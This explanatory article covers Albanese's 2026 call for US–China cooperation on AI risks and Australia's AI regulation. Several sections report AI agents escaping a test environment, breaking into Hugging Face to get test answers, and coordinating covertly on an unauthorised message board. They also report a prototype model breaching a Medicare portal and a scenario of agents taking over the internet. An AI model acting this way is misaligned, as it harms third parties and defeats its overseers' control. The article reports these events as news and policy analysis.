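# Anthony Albanese's call for US–China cooperation on AI risks

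## Why AI risk was on leaders' agendas in September 2026

On 20 September 2026, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called on the United States and China to cooperate on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). World leaders were about to gather in New York for the UN General Assembly, and US President Donald Trump was about to receive the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington. In the ten weeks before Albanese spoke, one company's AI systems had broken into another company's computers, a researcher had resigned with a widely read warning, and the head of a leading AI company had asked the whole industry, including his own company, to slow down.

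### Frontier models and their dangers

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can draft a letter, write software and work through a scientific problem. A model that counts as frontier in January may not by December if more capable models have appeared. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps and operate other software without a person approving each step. An agent's mistakes can therefore be actions, such as an intrusion into somebody's network, as well as wrong answers.

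One danger is misuse, where a person uses a model to do harm. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are the usual examples, because both require expertise that a capable model might supply. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, said on 10 September that it had blocked attempts to use them for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026).

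Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, can happen even when no user means harm. Developers train models to reach goals, and a model may reach them in ways nobody wanted, which researchers call misalignment. The risk depends partly on the developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), points to how carefully models are trained, how well people can see what a model is doing internally, and whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

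The race between developers harms nobody directly, but it makes both other dangers worse. A company that spends three more months on testing may lose customers to a rival that does not, and governments reason similarly about rival states. Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race", AP reported. A country can require safety tests by law, but ending the race takes diplomacy because no country can do it alone.

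### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July the company announced that an intruder had entered part of its internal systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole operation to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not yet know whose system it was. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and the company's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public.

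Five days later OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, said that the AI was its own. It had been testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their tendency to refuse such work for the test. The models had no direct internet access in the test environment, but they found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke in to get them. The test did not involve attacking another company. OpenAI called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident" and later reported that the models had also got into accounts on four other services.

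The damage was small. Hugging Face's staff and software detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI shut down the most capable of the models involved, so on a strict definition this was at most a brief loss of control. The alarm came from how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an outside contractor and two staff members of METR, an AI-testing organisation, found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security failure, but later, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, traced it to models that resorted to misaligned strategies when a task was hard. Patching a hole in a company's defences does not fix that problem, because a model with this tendency may look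 for another hole.

The episode also exposed a gap in the rules. In June Trump had signed an executive order that lets the federal government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before their public release, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*. The model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a check shortly before release would not have covered it.

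### A resignation and a proposal to slow down

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, adding that both were "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives choose milder words for the press. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces the posts, the first of which had 172 million views when Mok copied it.

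Coxon's resignation offered testimony but no new measurements, and outsiders cannot check what executives say in private. It carried unusual weight because someone inside the company agreed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making models reliably do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

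Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei published his own proposal, which asked companies to improve their models more slowly. He had already asked in June for mandatory testing of advanced models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face incident. Amodei feared that a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months by linking hijacked computers into a lasting network.

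His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access of the kind an employee has. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step immediately and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies.
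2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement between competitors raise legal problems, so governments would have to help.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verification, meaning the ways in which each party checks that the others are keeping an agreement.

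Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thinks the idea made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one might behave. Researchers can learn a great deal from present models, and he thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

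The first step would have covered OpenAI's prototype, since the evaluators would be inside the company long before any release. Only the third step bears on Albanese's call, and it is the least developed. The plan's summary offers an attempt at coordination and a warning about verification. This step is also in tension with Amodei's view that Washington should slow China's progress, partly by keeping its restrictions on sales of the most advanced AI chips, though he concedes that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported both points and the response from China's foreign ministry, which spoke of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

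Two rivals responded within hours, but neither backed the whole plan. The Australian broadcaster SBS News said they had backed "elements" of it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would commit to one of the proposals and would "have more to share soon". Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote that "Dario is right", but AP reported no commitment from him. Some critics had dismissed earlier warnings of this kind as attempts to hype the industry, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing for possible stock market listings. The suspicion is reasonable, but it fits Coxon badly because he had given up his job.

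### Why the United States and China matter most

Very few countries produce leading AI models. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from third-placed South Korea. "Notable" is a wider category than "frontier", so these counts if anything understate how concentrated frontier development is. MeriTalk (2026), reporting on the same survey, put the number of American data centres at 5,427, more than ten times the number in any other country, and US private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025.

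How far China trails the US in AI is disputed, and estimates changed during 2026. In March the best American model led the best Chinese one by just 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). On 9 October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, still put the gap at around 3% and called it the lowest on record. By late November *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) described a lag of up to nine months.

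The widest gap between American and Chinese models appears in the rankings of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. On 8 December its top ten came entirely from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, noted that the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, ranked twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind the leader. In January the gap had been 4 points. Part of the change comes from a new version of the test, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex work by agents, where Chinese models are weaker. But the best American score also rose by 7 points in little more than a month while the best Chinese score rose by 1, so the American lead did grow that autumn.

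China matters to AI safety even though its models lag by some months. Many Chinese developers release models that anyone can download and run, and users can strip out the safeguards. China also has dozens of strong AI companies, compared with three American frontier companies, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). Hugging Face's analysis of the July attack shows how far open Chinese models have spread. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but safety filters blocked the material, so they ran GLM-5.2, one of the Chinese models, on their own computers, Hugging Face explained.

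An agreement that left out either country would therefore fail to address a large part of the problem. Each government also had a reason to be wary of limits on AI. Trump argued that regulation would let China overtake the United States, and Beijing accused Washington of seeking a monopoly. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told a reporter for an article published by ABC News that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, and that at the Washington summit the two presidents needed only to "create political space by acknowledging AI poses risks to both countries".

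### Albanese and the middle powers

Albanese leads the Australian Labor Party and has been Prime Minister since May 2022. Australia, like Canada and Finland, is a middle power, a state with diplomatic and economic weight that is not a superpower. It is a military ally of the United States, and China is its largest trading partner. No Australian company makes any of the top ten AI models, so the government cannot slow frontier AI development by regulating domestic companies. It can regulate how Australians use AI, and it can try to persuade the two governments whose companies lead the field.

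The main events from June to November 2026, in order:

- June: Trump's executive order on examining advanced AI models before release.
- 16 July: Hugging Face's announcement of the break-in.
- 21 July: OpenAI's statement that its own models were responsible.
- 8 September: Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.
- 12 September: Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier.
- 20 September: Albanese's call for the United States and China to cooperate on AI risks.
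- 21 September (New York time): "A call for control of frontier AI models", a joint statement by more than 20 leaders.
- Late September: the UN General Assembly debate, and Trump's rejection of global controls on AI.
- Late September: the summit between Trump and Xi in Washington.
- September: the agreement between the United States and China to set up a line of communication on AI incidents.
- November: the summit in Shenzhen, China, of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies that includes the United States, China and Australia.

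## What Albanese said, and why he said it then

Albanese made his call twice, and both sets of remarks became public within a few hours. He spoke to reporters at Apple's headquarters in Cupertino, California, after meeting Tim Cook, the company's executive chairman and former chief executive. He also gave an interview to *Insiders*, a Sunday political programme on Australia's public broadcaster, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation. Foreign news agencies combined the two sets of remarks, and some outlets reported a firmer proposal than his quoted words support.

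### The dates

Albanese was starting a week-long visit to the United States, where he planned to argue for reining in big technology companies, according to The Queenslander's *Albanese arrives in US for UN summit and big tech talks* (2026). Canberra was 17 hours ahead of California that week and 14 hours ahead of New York, so American and Australian reports of the same event often carry different dates.

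| Event | Date in Australia | Date in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting with Cook and remarks to reporters | Sunday 20 September | Saturday 19 September |
| Broadcast of the *Insiders* interview | Sunday 20 September | Saturday 19 September |
| Remarks to reporters in New York | Monday 21 September | Sunday 20 September |
| Joint statement by more than 20 leaders | Tuesday 22 September | Monday 21 September |
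| Trump's UN speech and gala dinner | Wednesday 23 September | Tuesday 22 September |

The usual date for the call, 20 September, is therefore the Australian one. 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the interview, *澳大利亚总理：希望中美开展合作* (2026) ("Australian Prime Minister: hopes China and the US will cooperate"), went online at 10:42 on Sunday morning in Beijing, when it was still Saturday evening in California.

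### At Apple and on *Insiders*

The closed-door Apple meeting lasted an hour, and child safety took up much of it. Albanese told reporters afterwards that companies need safety mechanisms and have to assure the public that they work, and that national governments need to reinforce this with their own action. He also wanted countries to discuss "what the global framework is for the rollout of AI", since the technology was moving very quickly. "We need to make sure that humans remain in control," he added. These quotations come from The Queenslander's *‘Proud moment’* (2026), a report by the Australian news agency AAP.

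"The truth is they're the big two giants here," Albanese said of the United States and China on *Insiders*, "and so we want to see cooperation." He said Trump would of course "act in the interests of the United States", but there was also "a need for all of us to act in the interests of humanity". Bloomberg's report of the interview, published in India by Business Standard as *Australian PM Albanese urges world to act for humanity in AI race* (2026), also paraphrases him as saying that middle powers have an important role in reducing the risks and that leaders at the UN would discuss an international framework in the following days.

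Albanese's call is one short sentence expressing a wish. He argued that the US and China have to work together because they dominate AI. The figures on models and data centres support the claim that they dominate.

His remark about Trump is more interesting because he conceded so much. Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax" and said that slowing down could let China catch up. Albanese did not dispute that reasoning. He accepted that an American president puts America first and added a second duty, so Trump could reply that the first matters more. A stronger argument is that an AI system beyond anyone's control would endanger Americans as much as anybody else, so cooperation would also serve America's national interest. Samm Sacks came close to this argument with her suggestion for the Washington summit. In the sentences Bloomberg quoted, Albanese did not make it, or a comparable one about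 Xi and China's interests.

### The comparison with the nuclear treaty

The boldest idea attached to the call is that the US and China should agree on something like the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, but the evidence for this idea is weaker than for the rest.

The strongest version of Albanese's call appears in *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026), published in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. It reported that he had called for a global AI pact between the US and China, along the lines of a nuclear non-proliferation treaty, with rules to ensure that humans "remain in control". On 20 September the Turkish agency Anadolu reported, in Sabah's *Avustralya’dan ABD ve Çin’e yapay zeka çağrısı* (2026) ("A call from Australia to the US and China on AI"), that he had urged the two countries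 to work on a framework similar to the treaty. This is a milder request, because countries can work on a framework without committing to sign a pact.

Neither outlet quoted him making the comparison. The Information Age sentence quotes only the words "remain in control", and in AAP's report from Cupertino he used that phrase about AI in general, without mentioning a treaty. Anadolu placed all his remarks at Apple, including the one about two giants, which Bloomberg said he made on *Insiders*. Anadolu probably merged the two occasions, so its account does not establish where he mentioned the treaty either.

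Bloomberg did not mention the NPT comparison, and neither did AAP in its reports on the Apple visit and Albanese's arrival in New York. Both news agencies would very likely have reported a formal proposal for a treaty between the world's two strongest powers. More likely, Albanese offered the NPT as an example of what countries can agree on when a technology frightens them, and some reporters presented it as a demand. He is on record as wanting cooperation between the two powers and a discussion about a global framework.

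### What he left open

The published remarks contain no draft text and no deadline. Albanese did not specify which AI models a framework should cover, either by their abilities or by the computing power used to train them. He named no body to check compliance and no penalty for cheating. He also left unclear whether the United States and China should make an agreement between themselves or join a wider one. The NPT comparison makes that question important because nearly every country belongs to that treaty.

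Albanese told reporters in New York only that AI needed "appropriate safeguards" and that he would argue for them "privately, the same as I will publicly". He did not ask for a pause, despite the headline of the Queenslander article that quotes him, *Albanese to advocate AI slowdown calls to Trump at UN* (2026). The calls for a slowdown came from Altman and Amodei, who happened to make them in the same weeks.

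By "rollout", Albanese probably meant the spread of AI in general, as he was answering questions outside a meeting about children's phones. Taken literally, the word means the release of a product to users, which would narrow his proposal considerably. A framework limited to releases would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Anyone turning his remarks into rules would have to decide early on whether those rules start at release or during training. Amodei had already answered that question in his plan, which put outside evaluators inside the companies.

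The vagueness of the call had some advantages. Australia has no frontier AI developer whose restraint it could offer in exchange, and a detailed plan would have given the US and China specific clauses to reject. More than 20 leaders were also about to publish their own text, which a rival Australian plan would have complicated. But the vagueness also makes it hard to tell whether the call succeeded, because "cooperation" could mean anything from a binding treaty with inspectors to two officials exchanging contact details.

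### Why that weekend

Albanese explained his call by citing how quickly AI was developing. That accounts for his concern, but AI had been developing quickly for years, so it doesn't explain why he spoke when he did.

The diplomatic calendar helps explain the timing of Albanese's remarks. He spoke at Apple five days, US time, before Xi was due in Washington on 24 September, and the UN's annual gathering of leaders fell in between. He told reporters in California that statements would emerge that week from nations that "recognise that we need to work together and co-operate". His interview opened a week of diplomacy that several governments had prepared together, and it focused attention on the US and China, the two powers absent from the joint statement, before that statement appeared.

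The idea of a deal at the summit was already going around in Australia. On 15 September, *Trump's Nobel dream could be a global AI safety net*, an article from the Lowy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank in Sydney, had argued that an agreement with China to tame the AI race might win Trump the peace prize he wants. Albanese saw the same opportunity but appealed to humanity rather than to Trump's vanity. He had also raised his concerns about AI with Cook in Cupertino, according to AAP, which did not report Cook's reply. Bloomberg reported that Cook and Altman expected to attend the White House state dinner for Xi.

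### The record on social media

When Albanese arrived in California, he could point to the success of Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16. The ban began in December 2025, and platforms had since deactivated millions of children's accounts. In a letter dated 5 June, Cook (2026) congratulated him on "significant global leadership" in protecting children online and announced that Apple would soon present new measures, which Cook then described to him by phone. In *Major announcement by Apple*, Albanese said Cook had told him the Australian ban partly inspired the changes, and other nations were now following with their own bans.

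In September, Albanese said in a statement quoted by Information Age that the visit showed that "when we draw a line in the sand, tech companies will step up". He described a "proud moment" to reporters and said governments have to make sure that technology companies meet their social responsibilities, because that is how the companies earn a social licence, meaning public acceptance of what they do.

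As a precedent for AI, Cook's letter supports the claim that a mid-sized country can be noticed, but it is weaker evidence that Australia changed what Apple does. Cook wrote that the company is "continuously enhancing" its tools for parents, so some of the new features might have come anyway. The statement that the ban partly inspired them also reached the public through the politician it flatters. Apple had little to lose, since it makes phones and the ban applies to social networks.

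The larger difference is in how far Australian law can reach. An Australian law on social media works because the platforms want Australian users and have to obey the law to get them. The dangers Albanese was talking about can arise while a company trains or tests a model in another country, before any Australian has used it. Threatening to close the Australian market would put little pressure on a laboratory whose main customers are elsewhere, and none on a government that regards AI as a matter of national power. His record gave Albanese a reason to be heard on AI, and perhaps the confidence to speak up, but it did not give him the same leverage.

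### A seat on the Security Council

Australia is also campaigning for a non-permanent seat on the UN Security Council in 2029 and 2030. The Queenslander's *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026) reports that Australia and Finland are so far the only candidates for the two seats allotted to the group of Western European and other states, and that the vote will not take place until mid-2028. Governments lobby for such votes years ahead, and the General Assembly, where every member has one vote, is the natural place to do it.

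AAP reported that Albanese was using the social media ban and Australia's work on AI risks as part of his pitch to other UN members. In a speech prepared for a summit on multilateralism in New York, he argued that middle powers "must accept their responsibility to play a stronger role". This is an attractive theme for a candidate because most UN members have no leading AI company and would have to live with whatever the Americans and Chinese build.

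Australia's bid for a seat explains why Albanese spoke so much about middle powers and partnership that week, but it hardly explains why he spoke about AI, a subject few leaders at the UN could avoid by then. Australia and Finland are currently the only candidates for two seats, so Australia has no rival to beat, though it still needs the support of two thirds of the members voting, and another country might yet enter. Finland also signed the same joint statement, so concern about AI does not set Australia apart from the other candidate.

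Albanese also had other reasons to be cautious. He wanted Trump to ease the war with Iran, which was driving up oil prices, and in August the two had discussed American tariffs on Australian goods. At home, his government was counting on AI for economic growth, and Anadolu reported that he had not ruled out changing copyright law to attract investment from AI companies. These interests gave him good reason to promise in New York to engage with the president "respectfully and constructively", and little reason to demand that American companies stop work.

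### How Australians responded

The call caused little open argument at home. The Queenslander carried AAP reports on 20, 21 and 22 September, and none of them quotes an opposition politician on the subject. The opposition may still have disagreed with Albanese. Reporters travelling with a prime minister mostly file what the prime minister says, and a wish for cooperation between two great powers gives an opponent little to attack compared with a bill or a treaty text.

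Doubts about the summit itself were easier to find. Independent Australia's *Trump-Xi talks unlikely to meet a world in crisis*, a commentary on an Australian politics site, argued that the world's crises, including the AI arms race, required cooperation that neither leader seemed willing or able to deliver. The commentary was not a reply to Albanese, but it is relevant to the main weakness in his call. He had explained why the US and China should cooperate but gave neither a new reason to do so.

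Foreign media reported the story quickly, but the first reports included no direct response to Albanese. Anadolu instead cited earlier statements, including Trump's claim that a sick conspiracy against AI and data centres pleased only China and the Chinese foreign ministry's warning against fearmongering. The Chinese summary on 凤凰网 included Trump's "hoax" remark and Albanese's appeal to humanity, but did not mention Xi's imminent visit to Washington.

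Albanese did not back down when Trump rejected controls on AI at the UN a few days later, AAP News' *'Wait and see'* reported. Still, the two men had a short, friendly conversation at Trump's gala dinner that evening, and Albanese posted a selfie of them, according to The New Daily's *Albanese meets Trump after President rejects AI call* (2026).

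## Australia's own rules for AI

When Albanese asked the United States and China to cooperate, Australia had no law written specifically for frontier AI models. He had announced a plan for new AI laws two months earlier, but it dealt mostly with data centres, where companies train and run AI. He did not announce duties for all frontier AI companies until November, after learning that one of OpenAI's models had broken into an Australian government website. The government did not expect to bring a bill to Parliament before early 2027, so most of the plan had yet to take effect in December 2026.

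### The speech of 15 July

In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney, Albanese announced "Australian Standards for AI" that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory". By standards he meant legislation rather than technical specifications. They would replace the non-binding expectations for data centres that the government had published earlier in the year, according to Telecompaper's *Australian government to introduce mandatory national standards for AI data centres*. On the day of the speech, Albanese also created an Office of AI in his department to coordinate the drafting, which was the only part of the plan that took effect at once.

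The speech settled an argument within the Labor Party, at least for a while. *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* (Middleton, 2026) describes a split between those who wanted light regulation and legal exemptions to attract frontier AI companies and those who wanted to restrict the technology. Albanese intervened just before the party's national conference with a policy that welcomed data centres but also regulated them.

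| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on social media accounts for under-16s | Law, in force since December 2025 | Child safety |
| Disclosure of automated decisions | Law, with duties starting on 10 December 2026 | Privacy and fairness |
| Energy and water rules for data centres | Promise, with a bill planned for early 2027 | Power bills and the environment |
| Artists' control over AI training | Promise, on top of existing copyright law | Culture and artists' income |
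| Digital Duty of Care | Promise, first made in November 2024 | Harm to users |
| Duties for frontier AI companies, and a regulator | Promise, with a bill planned for early 2027 | Loss of control and misuse |

The disclosure rule is the only one of these laws that deals with AI directly. It comes from a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act and is mainly about transparency, as the law firm Lander & Rogers points out. It does not restrict what an AI developer may build.

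### Energy and water

Albanese was most specific about electricity. Operators of new large data centres would have to underwrite new power supply, which means committing enough money for somebody to build it. They would also have to pay their full share of the cost of connecting to the grid and put at least as much energy into it as they take out. Because solar and wind power vary with the weather, operators would also have to support "firming", meaning backup such as batteries, pumped hydro or gas. *AI in Australia's interests*, the accompanying media release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, added a duty to cut consumption when the grid is under strain. Operators would also have to use as little water as possible and pay for any extra pipes and plants they need.

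States and local councils are responsible for planning in Australia, so Albanese took the idea to National Cabinet, where the Prime Minister meets the state and territory leaders. On 26 August they agreed that governments need to manage the effects of large data centres on energy, water and land, and that the Commonwealth would develop mandatory standards with the states and territories. The communiqué, the Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2026), contains no agreed figures. A consultation paper followed in September, with submissions open until 9 October. It proposed that the standards apply to commercial data centres of 30 megawatts or more, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026).

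The proposed rules leave a large gap for data centres already under construction. When an ABC Sydney presenter asked about these centres in *Radio interview*, Albanese said "You can't retrofit" and added that many of them were smaller ones. The presenter had just said that 44 projects in New South Wales were seeking 11 gigawatts between them. That is an average of 250 megawatts each, more than eight times the proposed threshold. How much the standards achieve therefore depends on how many of these projects are approved before the law is in place. Ross Stitt (2026), in a commentary for a New Zealand news site, raises the same problem, writing that the wave of construction is well under way but the renewable power to supply it is not.

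### Artists' control over their work

Albanese promised that no company should use Australian books, music, art or news to train AI without the artist's control, including over the price. He called anything less "theft".

Part of this promise is a refusal to create a text and data mining exception, which would let AI developers copy works for training without asking. The law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, in *Five decisions that will define Australia's AI future*, understood the government to have confirmed this position. Artists complain that existing copyright law has not stopped AI companies from taking their work. Asked on ABC Sydney whether the law would have to change, Albanese said only that the government would examine the question. Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) described copyright reform as unresolved.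 Copying in an American data centre generally falls under American law, so it would also be difficult to control with an Australian law.

On the evening of the speech, the television presenter Sarah Ferguson told Albanese that overseas investors had called it unrealistic to negotiate with every rights holder, and asked whether he would let a company like Anthropic walk away over copyright. In *Television interview*, Albanese confirmed that companies would have to negotiate but did not say he would let one leave. He was confident that Australia's advantages would bring significant investment anyway. The issue was still open in November, when The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), an AFP report, called a possible weakening of copyright law a major point of contention.

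### How safety entered the plan

The July speech put no safety duty on AI model developers. The media release listed "safety" among the requirements, between water and "other requirements", but did not explain what a company would have to do.

Five days later, ministers published the Australian Government's safety priorities for AI. The most important was a Digital Duty of Care, which the government had first promised in November 2024. This law would make AI companies responsible for designing safety into their products and for acting on potential harm before it happens. The other priorities covered privacy, safety at work, consumer law and the government's own use of automated decisions. Most of these measures would protect people who use AI or are subject to its decisions. A duty of care might, for example, make a company redesign a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself, but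 it would be poorly suited to dealing with a model that escapes from a laboratory before it has any users.

The September consultation went further. Companies training large models in Australia would have to meet binding safety and security requirements and report certain incidents to the federal government, International Business Times reported. But these rules would apply only to training in Australia, so a company could avoid them by training elsewhere.

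A break-in at a health statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance system, changed the government's approach. In June a prototype OpenAI model, still in training, looked for access to the portal and got past its restrictions into a section that held private files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general email address that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations.

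On 10 November Albanese announced new standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, and a regulator with power to impose significant penalties. A company would have to:

- let independent evaluators examine its models;
- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents.

This proposal is much stronger than September's because it applies to companies that operate in Australia, wherever they train their models. Under the law as announced, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare intrusion quickly and through a proper channel, and to keep security controls on a model still in training. Trump's executive order, by contrast, provides only for checks shortly before a model's release.

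Several details could still weaken the rules. Mills (2026) noted in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* that the government had not yet specified the civil penalties. The review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting and criminal penalties for the worst breaches, so accepting the recommendation on criminal penalties does not commit the government to creating them. It is also unclear whether evaluators could examine a model that a company never intends to release, such as the prototypes behind the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins.

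### The guardrails that never became law

Australia had come close to adopting general AI rules before. In September 2024, then industry minister Ed Husic published the Australian Government's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, which proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Gradient Institute's *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard* lists the proposal's three parts: a definition of high-risk AI, ten guardrails covering the whole life of a system, and several ways to enforce them. The guardrails would have bound both AI developers and the businesses that use AI. According to *Mandatory Guardrails*, a commentary on the consultation, the government's paper also recognised that AI could cause catastrophic harm, including through weapons.

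The guardrails never became law. In its *National AI Plan* (December 2025), the Australian Government moved away from them towards existing laws and a new safety institute. The plan's foreword set a goal of using AI to build "a fairer, stronger Australia" by improving services and creating jobs. Eleven months later, the government was again promising mandatory duties for AI developers. These duties are narrower because they apply only to frontier companies, but those are the companies whose models broke into other people's computers. If the government had legislated the guardrails in 2025, a reporting duty might have been in place before the Medicare intrusion.

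### The AI Safety Institute

The government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute in November 2025. Its job is to monitor and test AI systems, share what it learns and work with regulators, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia establishes new institute to strengthen AI safety* (2025). Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said the institute would "help identify future risks" so that the government could respond, the Qldr reported in *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*.

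The institute was still very young when Albanese spoke in California. On 22 July, Fraser (2026) described its general manager's appointment as recent. The institute can study any publicly available model, but it would depend on the developer's goodwill to examine an unreleased one, because none of its announced tasks includes a power to demand access, stop a release or fine anyone. OpenAI could have kept quiet about the Medicare intrusion without breaking any of the institute's rules.

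The regulator announced in November would have the powers that the institute lacks. The institute might then carry out or check evaluations for the regulator. This would be a sensible division of work, but the institute would need far more technical staff than a body that only gives advice.

### The social media ban as a precedent

In his July speech, Albanese used the ban on social media accounts for under-16s to argue that Australia could also regulate AI. People had told the government that it was too late to act, that the rule was too hard to implement and that its opponents were too powerful. The government went ahead, and by July more than 20 countries had adopted or were adopting their own age limits. He asked the audience to imagine how much better things would be if the world had acted ten years earlier, and said Australia was starting sooner with AI.

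There is good evidence that other countries copied the ban, but much weaker evidence that it keeps children off social media. Platforms deactivated millions of accounts they could identify as children's, but a child can open another one with a false age. Stitt, who calls the ban a "self-proclaimed success", refers to reports that most children get around it.

A social media ban that works for half of all children may still do those children a lot of good, and it may make it easier for parents to say no. Safety checks that catch half of all dangerous AI models would be much less reassuring, because a single model that gets through could do most of the damage. In both cases it is good to act early and for other countries to follow, but AI rules have to be more reliable.

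The United States has objected to Australian platform law on different grounds. Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, has accused Australia's online safety regulator of threatening Americans' freedom of speech, and in November 2025 he asked its head, Julie Inman Grant, to testify. The complaint is strongest against orders to remove posts worldwide, because they limit what Americans can read, and much weaker against an age limit for Australian children. A duty to report a hacking incident doesn't restrict anyone's speech, so the November safeguards should be easier to defend in Washington than the Digital Duty of Care, which could affect what a chatbot says. American companies may object to the cost of both.

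### What Australians think of AI

Australians use AI widely but have little faith in the companies behind it. In a survey that the country's privacy regulator published in May 2026, 4% of respondents trusted AI companies and 96% wanted conditions on the use of AI, Stitt reports. Other questions concerned specific protections:

- 81% wanted the right to have a human review a decision made by AI.
- 76% wanted limits on how long AI providers can keep personal information.
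- 68% wanted tests of AI decisions for bias and discrimination.

A government could cite the 96% figure to justify regulating AI, but the figure offers little guidance on how, because almost anyone can agree to "conditions" without agreeing on which ones. The survey's specific questions are about privacy and fairness, so it is also poor evidence of public support for controls on frontier models. At a roundtable described in Minderoo's *AI Roundtable Outcome Report*, one participant called the public's doubts rational, since people "don't see a lot of overt governance and regulation of AI".

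### Hopes for growth, and the critics

The government is seeking investment from the AI companies it intends to regulate. Albanese spoke of higher productivity, new jobs, better cancer screening and more AI development in Australia, where land and sunlight are plentiful. *Getting it right* (2026), the September consultation paper from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, argues that the country "cannot afford to forgo data centre investment" and could become the "infrastructure partner" for its region. OpenAI is already involved in building a huge data centre on the edge of Sydney.

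Some critics find the plan too weak. Ferguson told Albanese that Husic, no longer a minister by then, had called the term "social licence" almost meaningless for a technology this powerful. Albanese replied that companies want public acceptance, and that mandatory rules were coming in any case. Ferguson also asked why Australia was not investing public money in its own computing capacity, as Canada and Britain were. Albanese said that most of the money would be private and that Australian rules would protect Australian sovereignty. But while rules can govern a foreign company's data centre, they don't give Australia a computer or a model of its own if the company leaves.

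The Australian Council of Trade Unions wanted enforceable agreements requiring employers to consult workers before introducing AI. When Ferguson asked Albanese whether he supported this, he praised businesses that "bring their workforce with them" and left the details to bargaining between employers and unions. He could point to a recent employment department report that found no evidence of broad upheaval in the labour market. But that finding describes the past, and slow adoption by companies may partly explain it.

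Commenting on the July plan, Matulionyte, a law professor at Macquarie University, welcomed the promise to artists but wanted much more work on other risks, including disinformation, unsafe health apps and threats to public security. The government added the missing safety duties four months later.

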